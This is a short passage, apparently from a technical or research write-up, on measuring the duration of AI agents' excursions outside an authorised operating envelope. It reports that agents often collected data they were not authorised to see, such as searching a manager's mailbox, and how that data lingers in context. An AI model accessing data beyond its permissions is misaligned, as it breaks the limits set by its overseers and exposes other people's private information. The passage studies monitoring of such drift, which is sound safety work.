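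To measure duration, the operator would have to log when each excursion starts and ends. Most of the drift consisted of agents collecting data they were not authorised to see, usually early in the run, and the end of such an excursion is hard to define. A search of the manager's mailbox takes one step, but the messages it finds stay in the agent's context and can influence every later reply. The excursion ends at the next step if the envelope restricts only tool calls, but if the envelope also forbids using unauthorised data, the excursion lasts until software clears the agent's context of those messages and everything the agent has written since finding them.
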